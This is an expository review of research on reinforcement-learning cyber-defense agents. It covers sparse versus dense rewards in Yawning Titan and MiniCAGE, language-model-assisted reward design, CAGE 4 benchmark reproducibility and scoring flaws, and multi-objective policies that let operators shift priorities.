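In the 2026 study, Bates and colleagues compared five rewards in Yawning Titan and four in MiniCAGE, the repaired version of CAGE 2. They trained 25 defenders from scratch in every configuration and tested each one for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The whole project took about 1,478 processor-days.

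The researchers set up Yawning Titan as a chain of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines, with the attacker entering at a fixed point. The defender could scan the network or restore a machine, and in the extended version it could also place a decoy. The complex dense reward deducts 1 point per compromised machine, 0.5 for restoring a machine, 0.25 for placing a decoy and 0.1 for doing nothing. It is a simplified version of the rewards in popular gyms. The researchers describe the values in Yawning Titan's own reward as arbitrary.

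The table gives the average ground truth scores for defenders trained with PPO. The Yawning Titan column averages scores across all network sizes and turn orders, with decoys available.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step | Yawning Titan score | MiniCAGE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet | 2.69 | 1.29 |
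| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised machine | (not used) | 6.29 | (not used) |
| Complex dense | −1 per compromised machine, plus action penalties | Standard CAGE 2 reward | 6.21 | 1.41 |

In the Yawning Titan results, the attacker held about a third as many machines against defenders trained with the best sparse reward as against those trained with the complex dense one. The gap was widest on large networks. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 defenders trained with the sparse positive reward found the best possible policy, and none of those trained with the dense reward did.

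In that setting, the dense negative reward has the same best policy as the sparse positive one, so it did not set the wrong priorities. A defender that restores the entry machine at every step ends each step with a clean network and receives no penalty. PPO failed to find this policy when trained on the dense reward.

The dense reward may work less well partly because its totals are so large. Under it, a defender that has lost most of a 50-machine network can expect future rewards that total thousands of points below zero, while the sparse positive reward never adds up to more than 100. The team had a related problem when it added constants to the sparse reward. In theory this leaves the best policy unchanged, but in the standard PPO software it produced large errors in the defender's estimates of future reward, and the updates that corrected those errors crowded out the updates that improved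 the policy. Training worked well again after the team separated the two kinds of update and adjusted some settings. Nobody appears to have tested whether a similar change would fix training with the dense rewards.

The team ruled out the simpler explanation that the sparse positive reward won because it is positive, while the three rewards that performed badly contain only penalties. They trained defenders with 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise, which keeps the same structure without the positive number. On a 10-machine network, these defenders did about as well as the originals. A dense reward of +1 for every clean machine did about as badly as the dense penalties.

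In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive reward reduced the average score (lower is better) by only about 9 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap slightly (1.24 to 1.34 for the sparse positive reward, 1.31 to 1.51 for the standard one). Defenders trained with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and usually picks the highest, had a similarly small advantage with the sparse positive reward. The standard reward did better in the worst 5 percent of cases, which matter most to a security team that mainly fears rare disasters, with an average of 2.02 compromised machines compared with 3.11 under the sparse positive reward.

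### When nobody knows who moves first

Because attackers on a real network don't wait for their turn, Bates and colleagues trained Yawning Titan defenders under three turn orders: attacker first, defender first, and a mixed order. In the mixed order, the side that moves first is chosen at random at the start of each episode and then alternates every step, so the attacker regularly gets two moves in a row.

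With the attacker always moving first, PPO defenders averaged 0.90 compromised machines under both the sparse positive and sparse positive-negative rewards, which include a bonus for a clean network, and 5.65 under the complex dense reward. With the mixed order, the averages rose to 6.91 for the sparse positive reward, 4.50 for the sparse positive-negative and 13.24 for the complex dense. The team trained and tested each defender on the same order, so the increases reflect a harder task. They don't measure how a trained defender performs when the order changes.

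The results depended heavily on the learning algorithm. DQN defenders averaged 1.23 and 1.42 with the same two sparse rewards under the mixed order, so good policies existed, but PPO often failed to find them. With the complex dense reward, DQN defenders still averaged 8.24.

Turn order also changed what the defenders did. When the attacker moved first, defenders trained with the sparse positive reward restored a machine at all 100 steps of the average episode. When the defender moved first, they placed decoys 99 percent of the time and hardly restored anything. Neither strategy would make sense on a real network, which has no fixed turn order. Both are rational in the simulator because it fixes the turn order and the reward does not penalize either action.

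### Why the clean start matters

A sparse reward can still be given often. The sparse positive reward depends on a single condition, but each episode starts with that condition met or nearly met, so the defender can earn its first point almost immediately and only has to learn how to keep earning points. The military convoy's reward in the previous section is sparse in a stricter sense, because the defenders learn nothing until the journey ends.

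The sparse negative reward has the opposite problem. On a long chain of machines, the attacker may never take every one within 100 steps, even against a poor defender, so the defender receives zero whatever it does. When the attacker moved first in the extended version of Yawning Titan, defenders trained with this reward averaged 0.0, the highest possible score, while the attacker held an average of 9.3 machines. Even if the attacker sometimes takes every machine early in training, this happens less often as the defender improves, so the defender stops getting feedback before it performs well.

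The sparse positive reward doesn't guarantee frequent feedback either. Bates and colleagues found in 2025 that feedback becomes infrequent when the defender moves first and has no decoys. The attacker can then compromise a machine after the defender's move, so a step ends clean only when the attacker does nothing, which happens in one step in ten. On a 50-machine network, defenders trained with the sparse positive reward averaged 12.68 compromised machines, compared with 8.30 for those trained with the dense reward. Adding decoys gave the defender a way to keep the network clean, and the sparse positive average fell to 1.36.

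A defender deployed midway through a breach might face the same difficulty, since it would have to clean up the whole network before earning any reward. The 2026 study didn't test this. It cautions that sparse rewards work well in cyber defense partly because episodes start from a clean or nearly clean network, and it does not claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere.

Hicks and colleagues turned these findings into advice for people who build training gyms. They recommend rewarding a few states that the defender can feasibly reach, and perhaps training on small networks before larger ones. Their guidelines came from a workshop with 25 experts, but Hicks and Bates worked on both the guidelines and the experiments, so the advice is not independent confirmation of the findings.

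### Were the sparse-reward defenders better aligned?

Bates and colleagues make the bolder claim that sparse rewards can give MiniCAGE defenders policies closer to what security teams want, including sparing use of costly actions. They base this claim on counts of what happened in an average 100-step episode against B-line.

| Average per episode | Sparse positive | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
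| Privileged access to user machines | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Privileged access to enterprise servers | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access to the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| *Restores* of user machines | 62.93 | 16.31 |
| *Restores* of enterprise servers | 3.01 | 57.36 |
| All *Restores* | 66.33 | 85.58 |

Defenders trained with the sparse positive reward fought the attacker on the user machines and rarely let it get further. Those trained with the standard reward let it reach the enterprise servers and used most of their *Restores* there. The team links this to the penalties in the CAGE 2 reward, which make a *Restore* on a user machine seem not worthwhile. Under the sparse reward, the defender stops earning points whether a user machine or a server is compromised, so it has good reason to deal with a compromised user machine early.

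Most security teams would probably prefer to stop an intruder at the workstations. But the operational server keeps the factory running, and the attacker disrupted it about nine times as often under the sparse reward, though still only about once every three or four episodes. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the factory loses when the server stops, which the ground truth score does not include.

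The sparse positive reward may encourage this weakness. The defender earns nothing once one machine is compromised, and still earns nothing if the attacker goes on to stop the factory, so its only reason to limit the damage is to get back to a clean network sooner. This could explain the poor results in the worst 5 percent of cases, although the team suspects the cause is too little exploration during training and thinks further tuning might help.

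Adding a penalty for disruptions did not reduce them. Defenders trained with the sparse positive-negative reward, which includes this penalty, allowed 2.56 disruptions per episode, far more than defenders trained without it. Defenders trained with the sparse negative reward, which is based only on disruptions, allowed 4.93. These results are evidence against the idea that a simple reward reliably produces the behavior it specifies.

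The team also scored its defenders by the standard CAGE reward. Defenders trained on the sparse positive reward averaged −1.37 per step, worse than the −0.99 of those trained on the standard reward. Their median was slightly better (−0.97 against −1.09), but their bad cases were much worse. The sparse policy is better aligned only for an organization that worries more about an intruder on its enterprise servers than about occasional stoppages.

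### Asking a language model to set the prices

Other researchers have kept the detailed rewards and tried to get better advice about what to put in them. For *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a team at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gave Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 a description of the Cyberwheel gym and a reward written with help from security experts. They then asked it for changes that would make the defender more proactive.

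The defender had three choices on a 15-host network: place a decoy, remove one, or do nothing. The experts' reward was −20 points for placing a decoy and 0 for doing nothing. Claude's first version gave 20 points for each decoy, plus 2 more at every later step, and deducted 5 for doing nothing. The team asked for a version that still penalized decoys, and the second version deducted 5 points for either placing a decoy or doing nothing, plus small recurring penalties.

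Claude also rewrote the defender's penalties for the attacker's actions, to represent an aggressive attacker and a stealthy one. Only these penalties changed while the attacker's script stayed the same, so the experiment compared nine reward functions against one attacker.

The team measured how long the attacker took to do its first real damage, which is a fair measure because it doesn't depend on any of the rewards. They report the number of steps the attacker needed in at least 95 percent of 50 test episodes. With the original values for the attacker's actions, the defender trained on the experts' reward held the attacker off for 15 steps, and those trained on Claude's two versions each did so for 11. With the stealthy values, the defender trained on Claude's second version lasted 18 steps and the other two lasted 13. With the aggressive values, the defender trained on Claude's second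 version lasted 15 steps, the one trained on Claude's first version 12, and the one trained on the experts' reward 10.

Claude's first version of the reward is an example of shaping gone wrong. It encouraged the defender to place decoys, which were supposed to delay the attacker. Under the original attacker values, this defender placed many more decoys than the others did, but the attacker got through four steps sooner than it did against the experts' defender.

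The second version looks more promising, but the evidence is limited. Five percent of 50 episodes is two or three, so the reported figures depend on a few unlucky episodes. The experiment also can't support the team's recommendation to switch between defenders according to the attacker's style, because that style never changed.

### Small bonuses for taking advice

In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) use a language model more cautiously. They keep the standard CAGE reward and train with PPO on both CAGE 1 and CAGE 2. They periodically show Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, up to 20 recent cases in which the attacker had just spread to a new machine. For each affected machine, the model recommends an action such as *Analyse*, *Remove* or *Restore*.

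The defender can ignore the advice. During training, it earns a bonus of 0.01 points if it chooses the recommended action on a machine the attacker has just spread to, and smaller bonuses for related actions. The language model isn't used after training, so the finished defender is an ordinary policy that responds quickly and doesn't depend on an outside service.

Martinez and colleagues don't claim that the bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, but their small size limits the harm. If the bonuses are in the same units as the CAGE penalties, they can add at most one point to a 100-step episode, so the best policy with the bonuses can't score more than one point below the best policy without them. Their actual influence may be larger because the team normalized values during training.

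They compared their defenders with plain PPO and with potential-based shaping, using a potential computed from the defender's observations. The table shows average scores after 300,000 training steps, and its last column gives the result for the best of three shaping strengths.

| Game and attacker | With advice | Plain PPO | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
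| CAGE 1, Meander | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

The advice helped most early in training. After 100,000 steps against B-line in CAGE 2, the advised defenders averaged −61.3 and the plain ones −89.7. By the end, the gap had shrunk to less than four points. Potential-based shaping finished behind plain PPO in three of the four settings. It is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but that does not help the agent learn if the potential poorly reflects which states are good.

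It is unclear how much of the gain came from the language model. When the attacker spreads to a machine that the latest advice doesn't mention, the system automatically gives the full bonus for *Restore*. A fixed rule that always rewarded restoring newly infected machines might have worked nearly as well, but the experiments didn't test one. The bonuses also drew on a breakdown of the reward that identified compromised machines, which is better information than security teams usually get from alerts.

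Martinez and colleagues scored everything by the standard CAGE reward, over 20 episodes per evaluation. Their results show that advice can help a defender learn the CAGE priorities sooner, but not that those priorities are right, which the Turing team disputed.

### A weak opponent for the sparse rewards

However, the plain PPO results from Martinez and colleagues cast doubt on the Turing team's MiniCAGE comparison. Martinez and colleagues trained defenders on the standard reward for 300,000 steps, and these averaged −21.5 against B-line. Bates and colleagues trained theirs on the same reward against the same attacker for 2.5 million steps, but these averaged −0.99 per step, or about −99 per episode.

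Most of that loss came from the defenders' own actions. They used *Restore* about 86 times per episode and lost a point each time. A defender that averages −21.5 can't have used it more than about 21 times per episode on average. The sparse positive defenders used it 66 times, which is few only compared with an unusually wasteful baseline. On a real network, they would wipe a machine in two steps out of three.

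The two teams used different simulator versions and training settings, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Bates and colleagues say they used their software's default settings without tuning them, which is a reasonable way to treat all the rewards alike. But the defaults may suit some rewards better than others, and the simulator alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. Researchers could settle the question by computing a ground truth score for a defender trained well on the standard reward, of the kind that already existed in 2023, but no published study seems to have done so.

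## What does a benchmark score say about a defender?

The CAGE 2 results in the previous section showed that two teams can train defenders on the same reward against the same attacker and report scores that differ by a factor of almost five. To find out what a score depends on, researchers need defenders they can run repeatedly. CAGE 4 has two such defenders, with public code and trained networks. Rice and colleagues ran both for their 2026 audit and recorded what each agent did at every step and how the score changed.

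### The two reference defenders

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes the design behind KEEP, which treats the network as a graph. Each host is a node, and links connect hosts that communicate. A graph neural network combines information about each host and its neighbors. The policy then rates every possible action on every host, using the same weights for each host. A larger network only means more ratings, so KEEP can handle CAGE 4's random layouts without retraining. It finished fifth of 14 entries with an average of −193.68. King and colleagues call it the highest-placed entry that did not rely on heuristics, which implies that the four entries above it did.

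*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) describes H-MARL Expert, which divides the job between two learned policies. A hand-written rule checks for signs of compromise, such as a malicious file. If there are any, the rule selects a policy trained to recover machines. Otherwise, it selects one trained to investigate them. H-MARL Expert came out after the challenge, but its published average score of −129.53 would have placed third.

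None of the teams that beat KEEP released their code or trained networks, so researchers compare new defenders with KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which they can run.

Rice and colleagues reproduced both published scores closely. They also ran the two defenders through the same 100 scenarios of 500 steps each, which gave the figures in the last three rows.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Published average | −193.68 | −129.53 |
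| Reproduced average | −191.34 | −131.34 |
| 95% interval for the reproduced average | −202.61 to −180.07 | −140.61 to −122.08 |
| Average on the shared scenarios | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| *Restores* charged per episode | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Average against a disruption-focused attacker | −1,115.65 | −842.76 |

### A charge missing from the reward tables

The reward tables in the CAGE 4 README list penalties for failed user work and for attacks on services, but they omit the one point the simulator deducts for every *Restore*. A comment in the code describes this deduction as a flat penalty for the machine's downtime. Defenders already lose points when a user's work fails during the five steps a *Restore* takes, so the score may count some downtime twice.

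The charge for *Restores* makes up 41.4 percent of KEEP's total loss on the shared scenarios and 27.3 percent of H-MARL Expert's. KEEP scores 50.89 points lower than H-MARL Expert, and 40.3 of those points come from the charge for its extra *Restores*. Without the charge, KEEP would average about −110 and H-MARL Expert about −99.

Both defenders learned with the penalty in place and might behave differently without it, so this is only a recalculation of their scores. But it shows that H-MARL Expert leads mostly because it uses *Restore* half as often, and much less because it protects users' work better. Whether that makes it the better defender depends on whether a reset does as much harm as a user's failed task, which carries a one-point penalty in many zones.

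The developers had some warning that defenders lose points for actions such as *Restore*. Singh and colleagues mention the penalty, and the simulator applies it automatically during training. Someone who reads only the README and a table of scores would not know about it. In 2024, a user reported that the simulator did not track the *Restore* penalty consistently. The maintainers replied that they would probably keep the code as it was, so that later agents could still be compared with earlier ones, and revise the documentation instead.

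(The simulator also charges for a *Restore* that it discards because the agent is busy, which matters when a supervisor gives the orders and comes up in a later section.)

### The same defender gets different scores

A trained policy gives each action a probability, and the program picks an action at random according to those probabilities. A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and reusing the same seed reproduces the same picks. The CAGE 4 evaluation script fixes the seed for the environment but not for the policy, so repeating a test can give a different score. Rice and colleagues ran the same two-episode test twice and got −196.5 and −181.

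To measure this noise, they ran KEEP through the 100 scenarios four times, changing only the policy's seed. Scores on the same scenario had a standard deviation of 59.39 points, while differences between scenarios had one of only 21.03. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the policy's own sampling accounts for

59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 0.889

or 88.9 percent of the variance in KEEP's episode scores. This includes the knock-on effects of each random choice, since one different action changes what the attacker and the users do next. A few unusually erratic episodes contribute a lot. Without the five most variable ones, the share falls to 72.0 percent.

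With a total standard deviation of about 63 points, a leaderboard score averaged over 100 episodes has a standard error of 63/√100, or 6.3 points. The top two entries in CAGE 4 scored −113.81 and −118.46, a gap of 4.65. If both entries' scores vary as much as KEEP's, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 × 6.3, or about 8.9 points. Two 100-episode evaluations of the same defender would then differ by more than 4.65 points about 60 percent of the time. Each entry would need roughly 1,400 episodes for a gap that small to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level.

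Nobody outside the winning teams can check how noisy those entries are, but KEEP's four runs differed by as much as 14.9 points. Variation of that size could explain the gap of about 11 points that remains between KEEP and H-MARL Expert without the *Restore* charge, but not the full gap of about 51 points. The CAGE 2 leaderboard was more rigorous, using 1,000 episodes per condition and reporting 95 percent confidence intervals and the random seed.

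In greedy mode, a policy always takes its most probable action, which removes its randomness. With the same weights and the same 100 scenarios, switching to this mode lowered KEEP's average score from −187.32 to −552.22. Rice and colleagues do not explain the drop. One possibility is that a greedy policy keeps repeating an action that isn't working, while random choices eventually break the loop. A security team might well prefer a defender that always responds to the same evidence in the same way, but greedy mode nearly tripled KEEP's average loss. A benchmark report therefore needs to state which mode produced the score.

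### Training again gives a different defender

A published defender is usually one saved neural network from one training run. To find out how typical KEEP's is, Rice and colleagues trained the same design from scratch, after first repairing the released training program. That program used the same seed for all 25 training environments, so it trained on a single computer network layout. The team gave every update fresh layouts and made the random choices repeatable. The released program also generated 25 episodes per update but trained on only five, and the team kept using five.

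They trained three networks for 2,000 updates, after which improvement stops, according to a comment in the program. Their average scores were −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. This spread of 126.7 points is more than five times the width of the 95 percent interval for the released network. The third network matched the released network's score, and the other two scored lower.

Two of the networks were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may reflect how fast each one learned. Three runs is also a small sample; McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five trained policies, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Even so, the result is good evidence that someone who retrains KEEP can't predict their score from the published one. The released files don't record how long KEEP trained or how its developers chose the final network, so nobody can tell whether the published score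 came from a lucky run.

More training did not reliably help either. Rice and colleagues continued training the released network against a harsher attacker, using three seeds. Against that attacker, one of the resulting networks improved by 69.8 points, while the other two got worse by 52.1 and 124.2, each averaged over three evaluations.

### The attacker that causes six times the damage

CAGE 4's standard attacker spends much of its time exploring. When it has root on a machine in a subnet it has not yet scanned, it looks for more machines half the time and otherwise stops or degrades services. Rice and colleagues wrote a more destructive version called Wrecker, which explores only 5 percent of the time in that situation. Wrecker also takes a more direct route to root access, and when choosing its next target, it puts 64 percent of the weight on machines it already controls.

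Both defenders lost about six times as much against Wrecker as against the standard attacker. Wrecker's preference for machines it already controls seems to matter most. When it chose targets at random but kept its other changes, KEEP averaged −316.62, compared with −1,115.65 against the full version. CAGE 4 penalizes each disruption, so an attacker can keep doing damage by returning to the same machine.

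The available actions can contain Wrecker. A simple rule that restored compromised machines at most once every 30 steps averaged −274.88 against this attacker, but the rule could see the true state of the network, which no real defender can.

The choice of attacker also changes what contributes most to a defender's loss. *Restores* account for 41.4 percent of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker but only 6.6 percent against Wrecker, where the disruption itself dominates. H-MARL Expert scored better than KEEP against both attackers, although the size of their losses changed.

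An interest in disruption alone does not explain the sixfold increase. When Singh and colleagues tested H-MARL Expert against an attacker that targeted only the critical service, the defender averaged −173.17, compared with −129.53 against the standard attacker. It did better against a stealthier attacker, averaging −99.54, because that attacker spent so long on covert scanning.

### What counts as a correct recovery?

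Researchers sometimes report recovery precision next to the score. This is the share of a defender's recovery actions that were justified:

precision = useful recoveries / (useful recoveries + wasted recoveries)

Recovery precision looks more concrete than a reward, but its value depends on which recoveries count as useful. Rice and colleagues counted a *Restore* as useful if the attacker was on the machine just before the reset finished. By that standard, 45.6 percent of KEEP's restores were useful. On average, the attacker was present on 18.9 percent of the machines the defenders were protecting, so KEEP's precision was more than twice what random choice would achieve.

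They then counted a *Restore* as useful if the defender had received an alert about the machine since its last recovery. By this definition, the same defender's *Restore* actions had a precision of 71.6 percent. The definition is fairer in one respect, because a defender can act only on the evidence it has. But alerts in CAGE 4 are poor evidence. In a related test, the standard attacker was present on only 28.5 percent of the machines with an outstanding alert. A defender that clears alerts slowly also accumulates more machines on which any recovery counts as correct.

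Including *Remove* lowers KEEP's combined precision under the stricter definition to 33.3 percent, because only 24.1 percent of its *Removes* hit a compromised machine. The timing of the check also affects the score. Rice and colleagues at first checked each machine after the *Restore* had finished, when a successful reset had already removed the attacker. Nearly every useful *Restore* therefore looked wasted, and KEEP's precision came out below one percent until they corrected the mistake.

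A 2026 paper on ACDZero, a defender that searches ahead through possible moves, reports a recovery precision of 61 percent for KEEP and 71 percent for ACDZero but does not define which recoveries count as useful. KEEP's precision can be 45.6 or 71.6 percent depending on that definition, so the ten-point difference does not establish which defender recovers machines better.

Higher precision doesn't guarantee a higher score. Rice and colleagues let a rule with perfect information override KEEP whenever the rule found a compromised machine. Precision rose to 65.2 percent, but the average score was 5.5 points lower than KEEP's alone, a difference well within the noise. The rule also used more *Restores*, and the penalties for them offset the benefit of the damage it prevented.

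Singh and colleagues found a similar conflict between measures when comparing their own defenders. One version kept 85 percent of machines clean, compared with 81 percent for H-MARL Expert, and recovered them faster. But its precision was only 37 percent, against H-MARL Expert's 73 percent, and its score was about 126 points worse. For this reason, they report several measures side by side, which gives a security team more information than any single measure would.

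### How much of the score comes from learning?

H-MARL Expert's hand-written rule contributes a lot to its score. Singh and colleagues also trained a version that learned when to investigate and when to recover. It averaged −181.62, about 52 points worse than H-MARL Expert.

A defender's score also depends on the information it receives. Singh and colleagues tested this with ordinary PPO defenders, keeping the learning algorithm the same while adding information. A memory of earlier alerts improved the reward by 12 percent, evidence of malicious files by a further 42 percent, and records of attackers touching decoys by another 11 percent.

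Comparing KEEP with H-MARL Expert can't show whether graphs or hierarchies are better for cyber defense, because the defenders differ in what they observe, how they learn, and how much their designers decided for them. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give both designs the same information and test the hand-written parts separately.

### When the game itself has faults

A CAGE 2 score also depends on which version of the game produced it. *CybORG++* groups the faults described in earlier sections into three types: actions that do not work properly, a reward that only some exploits trigger reliably, and observations that miss intrusions.

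MiniCAGE, the faster version that comes with the repairs, changes the defender's task further. It replaces the various decoy actions with one per machine, which automatically sets up the strongest decoy. Which decoy is strongest depends on the scripted attacker's fixed ranking of exploits, so MiniCAGE builds that simulator artifact into the action. It also gives the defender extra information about scans and existing decoys.

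The developers compared MiniCAGE with the original by playing three fixed defenders against two attackers, with 500 episodes for each pairing. The rewards matched closely, which is good evidence that the two simulators respond alike to the same behavior. However, the comparison did not test defenders that learn. A learned defender has fewer choices and more information in MiniCAGE than in the original game, so its scores in the two are not directly comparable.

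### Problems across the wider research

McFadden and colleagues' review of 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 shows how common such weaknesses are in security research. They started with 1,603 papers, kept those that had appeared in leading venues or were often cited, and then filtered by topic. Two reviewers rated each paper for 11 common pitfalls. They initially agreed on 81.5 percent of the ratings, discussed the rest, and gave the paper the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was unclear.

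| Pitfall | Papers with the full problem | Papers with a partial problem |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete description of the task | 4 | 35 |
| Incorrect model of the task | 17 | 6 |
| No remedy for hidden information | 20 | 20 |
| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 |
| No analysis of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 |
| No evidence that training had settled | 28 | 19 |
| No case for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 |
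| Unclear whether gains came from the learned policy | 15 | 18 |
| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 |
| Assumptions that would fail in practice | 10 | 9 |
| No allowance for changing conditions | 23 | 13 |

Every paper had at least two of the pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. Nearly half of these were partial problems, so the average for full problems alone was about three.

The review covers security broadly, and only seven of its 66 papers are about autonomous cyber defense. McFadden and colleagues excluded systems with several learning agents, so the CAGE 4 defenders are not included. The counts are still relevant because the most common problems concern how researchers train and test their agents. Two thirds of the papers did not properly examine variation between training runs, which made a large difference when Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP.

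McFadden and colleagues also showed in MiniCAGE that turn order, an apparently minor assumption, can greatly affect scores. Defenders trained to move before the attacker averaged −17.2 when tested in that order, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Those trained with the attacker moving first dropped only from −15.8 to −21.0 when the order was reversed. A score from the usual turn order would have made the two groups look almost equally good.

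### What researchers should report with a score

Rice and colleagues checked five published tables that compare CAGE 4 defenders or attackers. None gave enough information to establish that its numbers were comparable. They recommend that researchers report:

- the exact trained network and code, and whether it is the released network or a retrained one
- the random seeds, the number of episodes, whether the policy sampled its actions or was greedy, and what any "±" figure measures
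- what they scored, by which rule, and in which version of the scenario
- which attacker the defender faced
- whether action counts refer to orders sent or actions carried out, how many *Restores* there were of each kind, and whether the simulator charged for them

Researchers use "±" to report different kinds of spread. Singh and colleagues report −129.53 ± 44.60, where 44.60 is the spread between individual episodes. Another paper reports ±0.87 for the same defender, but 0.87 is the spread between the averages of three runs of 500 episodes each. Someone comparing the two tables could easily conclude that one team had measured the defender about 50 times more precisely.

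Failing to specify which version of a defender was tested can also create an apparent advance. The paper on HC-MARL, another hierarchical defender, reported an average of −131.6 for its best version and compared it with −181.62 for H-MARL without the hand-written rule. H-MARL Expert, which includes the rule, has a published average of −129.53, so HC-MARL's 50-point lead disappears. HC-MARL also used seven defenders in a game designed for five, so even the corrected comparison is doubtful.

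The software also has a weakness that better reporting would not fix. The evaluation script adds up the reward returned by the entrant's own code, not the simulator's, as described in an open report in the simulator's issue tracker. An entrant could therefore change its own score, deliberately or by mistake. There is no evidence that anyone did, but organizers could remove the doubt by computing the total from the simulator's reward.

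Hicks and colleagues argue that researchers should look at more than the average reward, because it measures only how well a defender has optimized that particular reward. They suggest tracking which machines the attacker reaches and how often, and where the defender acts. The ground truth score in the previous section is one measure that is independent of the reward. CAGE 4's evaluation script does not record the true state of the network or the reward at each step, so researchers have to add their own tools to record them.

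Despite these limits, a CAGE 4 score can separate a competent defender from a useless one. A defender that does nothing averages −6,592.68 against the standard attacker. KEEP avoids about 97 percent of that loss, and H-MARL Expert avoids about 98 percent. The score can also be used to compare these two released networks under the standard rules, where H-MARL Expert beats KEEP by more than chance would explain. About four fifths of its lead comes from using fewer *Restores*.

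## Can operators change a defender's priorities without retraining it?

Using fewer *Restores* makes a defender better only if the score's penalty for a reset matches the harm it does. On a real network, that harm varies from day to day. Suppose an intruder is copying records from a company's database server. Restoring the server protects confidentiality by stopping the copying, but it interrupts availability because nobody can use the database until the server comes back. Most companies would restore it on a quiet Sunday, but some might wait if it were payday morning.

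Priorities can also shift within one incident. In April 2025, attackers got into the network of the Co-op, a British retailer, by impersonating an employee and having the account reset. Rob Elsey, who runs the company's technology, described the response in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). At first his team locked accounts and restricted remote access, which had a minor effect on some staff. The following week, software inside the network began trying to contact an attacker's website. Now facing a ransomware threat, the team accepted a large interruption, cutting off all communication in the affected zone and rebuilding about 40 key systems. Service returned after about two weeks, during which the company used backup procedures to order food for its stores.

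Changing priorities during an incident is normal practice. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US government's guidance, describes it as part of managing an incident. The guidance also describes a conflict that the simulators don't model, between recovering quickly and leaving the attacker in place for a while to learn more.

### Why one fixed reward can't follow the change

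Designers settle a learned defender's priorities before training starts. The training platform in *CSLE* (2026) makes the choice easy to see, because its objective has a single weight, η, for the value of keeping services running. In simplified form, the defender maximizes the discounted sum of

η × service − intrusion cost

Suppose a *Restore* would lose 3 units of service and avoid 6 units of intrusion damage. With η as the weight on service, restoring is worthwhile if 3η is less than 6, so a defender trained at η = 1 should learn to restore. If the company later decides that service matters three times as much, the defender should wait instead. It will still restore, because η influenced its training but is not one of its inputs.

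A single reward can handle a change that its designers foresaw. In CAGE 4, for example, the penalties change with the mission phase. But the designers scripted those changes, and an operator can't add a new one during an attack.

In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) also point out that doubling the weight on an objective doesn't necessarily double the result, so engineers have to guess at weights, train, look at the behavior and try again. Engineers then end up making trade-offs that the people responsible for the system should make. Some preferences also can't be expressed as a sum of points. For example, a company that can tolerate an hour's outage but not a day's does not value every minute of downtime equally.

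Designers can keep a separate score for each objective instead of combining them into a single reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that an agent can then act on its current goal while learning about goals it may have later.

### Training a policy for each trade-off

O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, tried this on the CAGE 2 network. They first split the standard reward into two objectives, one covering the attacker's access to machines and the other covering the defender's own *Restores* and disruptions of the operational server.

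The defender always achieved the best possible score on the second objective, zero, which requires no disruptions and no *Restores*. O'Driscoll and colleagues suggest that defenders may have learned to protect the operational server without resetting anything. That would be good play, not reward hacking. But a game with such an easy objective is a poor test of trade-offs, so the team enlarged the network from five user machines to nine and from three enterprise servers to six, and ran 512-step episodes to give the attacker more time to spread.

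They also built a game whose two objectives conflicted more sharply. The first was the whole CAGE 2 reward. The second gave points for each port (a numbered connection point for a service) that a simulated user could reach on a randomly chosen machine. Restoring a machine closes any ports the defender has opened there, so cleaning up an intrusion can reduce the second score.

The team used a version of PPO that estimates the results for each objective separately, then combines them with weights chosen before training. Each run produces one policy for one pair of weights. The team trained eleven policies, shifting weight from defense to user access in steps of 0.1. The table gives average scores for three of them.

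| Weight on defense / user access | Defense score | User-access score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0 / 1.0 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

The eleven policies approximate a Pareto front, a set of policies where improving on one objective means doing worse on the other. The middle policy doubles user access for a loss of about 470 defense points. Moving from there to the last policy adds only 14 percent more access and loses another 3,400 points. An operator could use these figures to make an informed choice, which a single score doesn't allow.

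In example episodes, switching the defender from one extreme policy to the other at step 256 changed its behavior accordingly. An operator can therefore change priorities mid-incident without retraining, if a policy for the new priority has already been trained. Training took about four hours per policy, or 44 hours for all eleven. With three objectives, varying the weights in steps of 0.1 gives 66 combinations, which would take 11 days to train, and a new network would require retraining them all.

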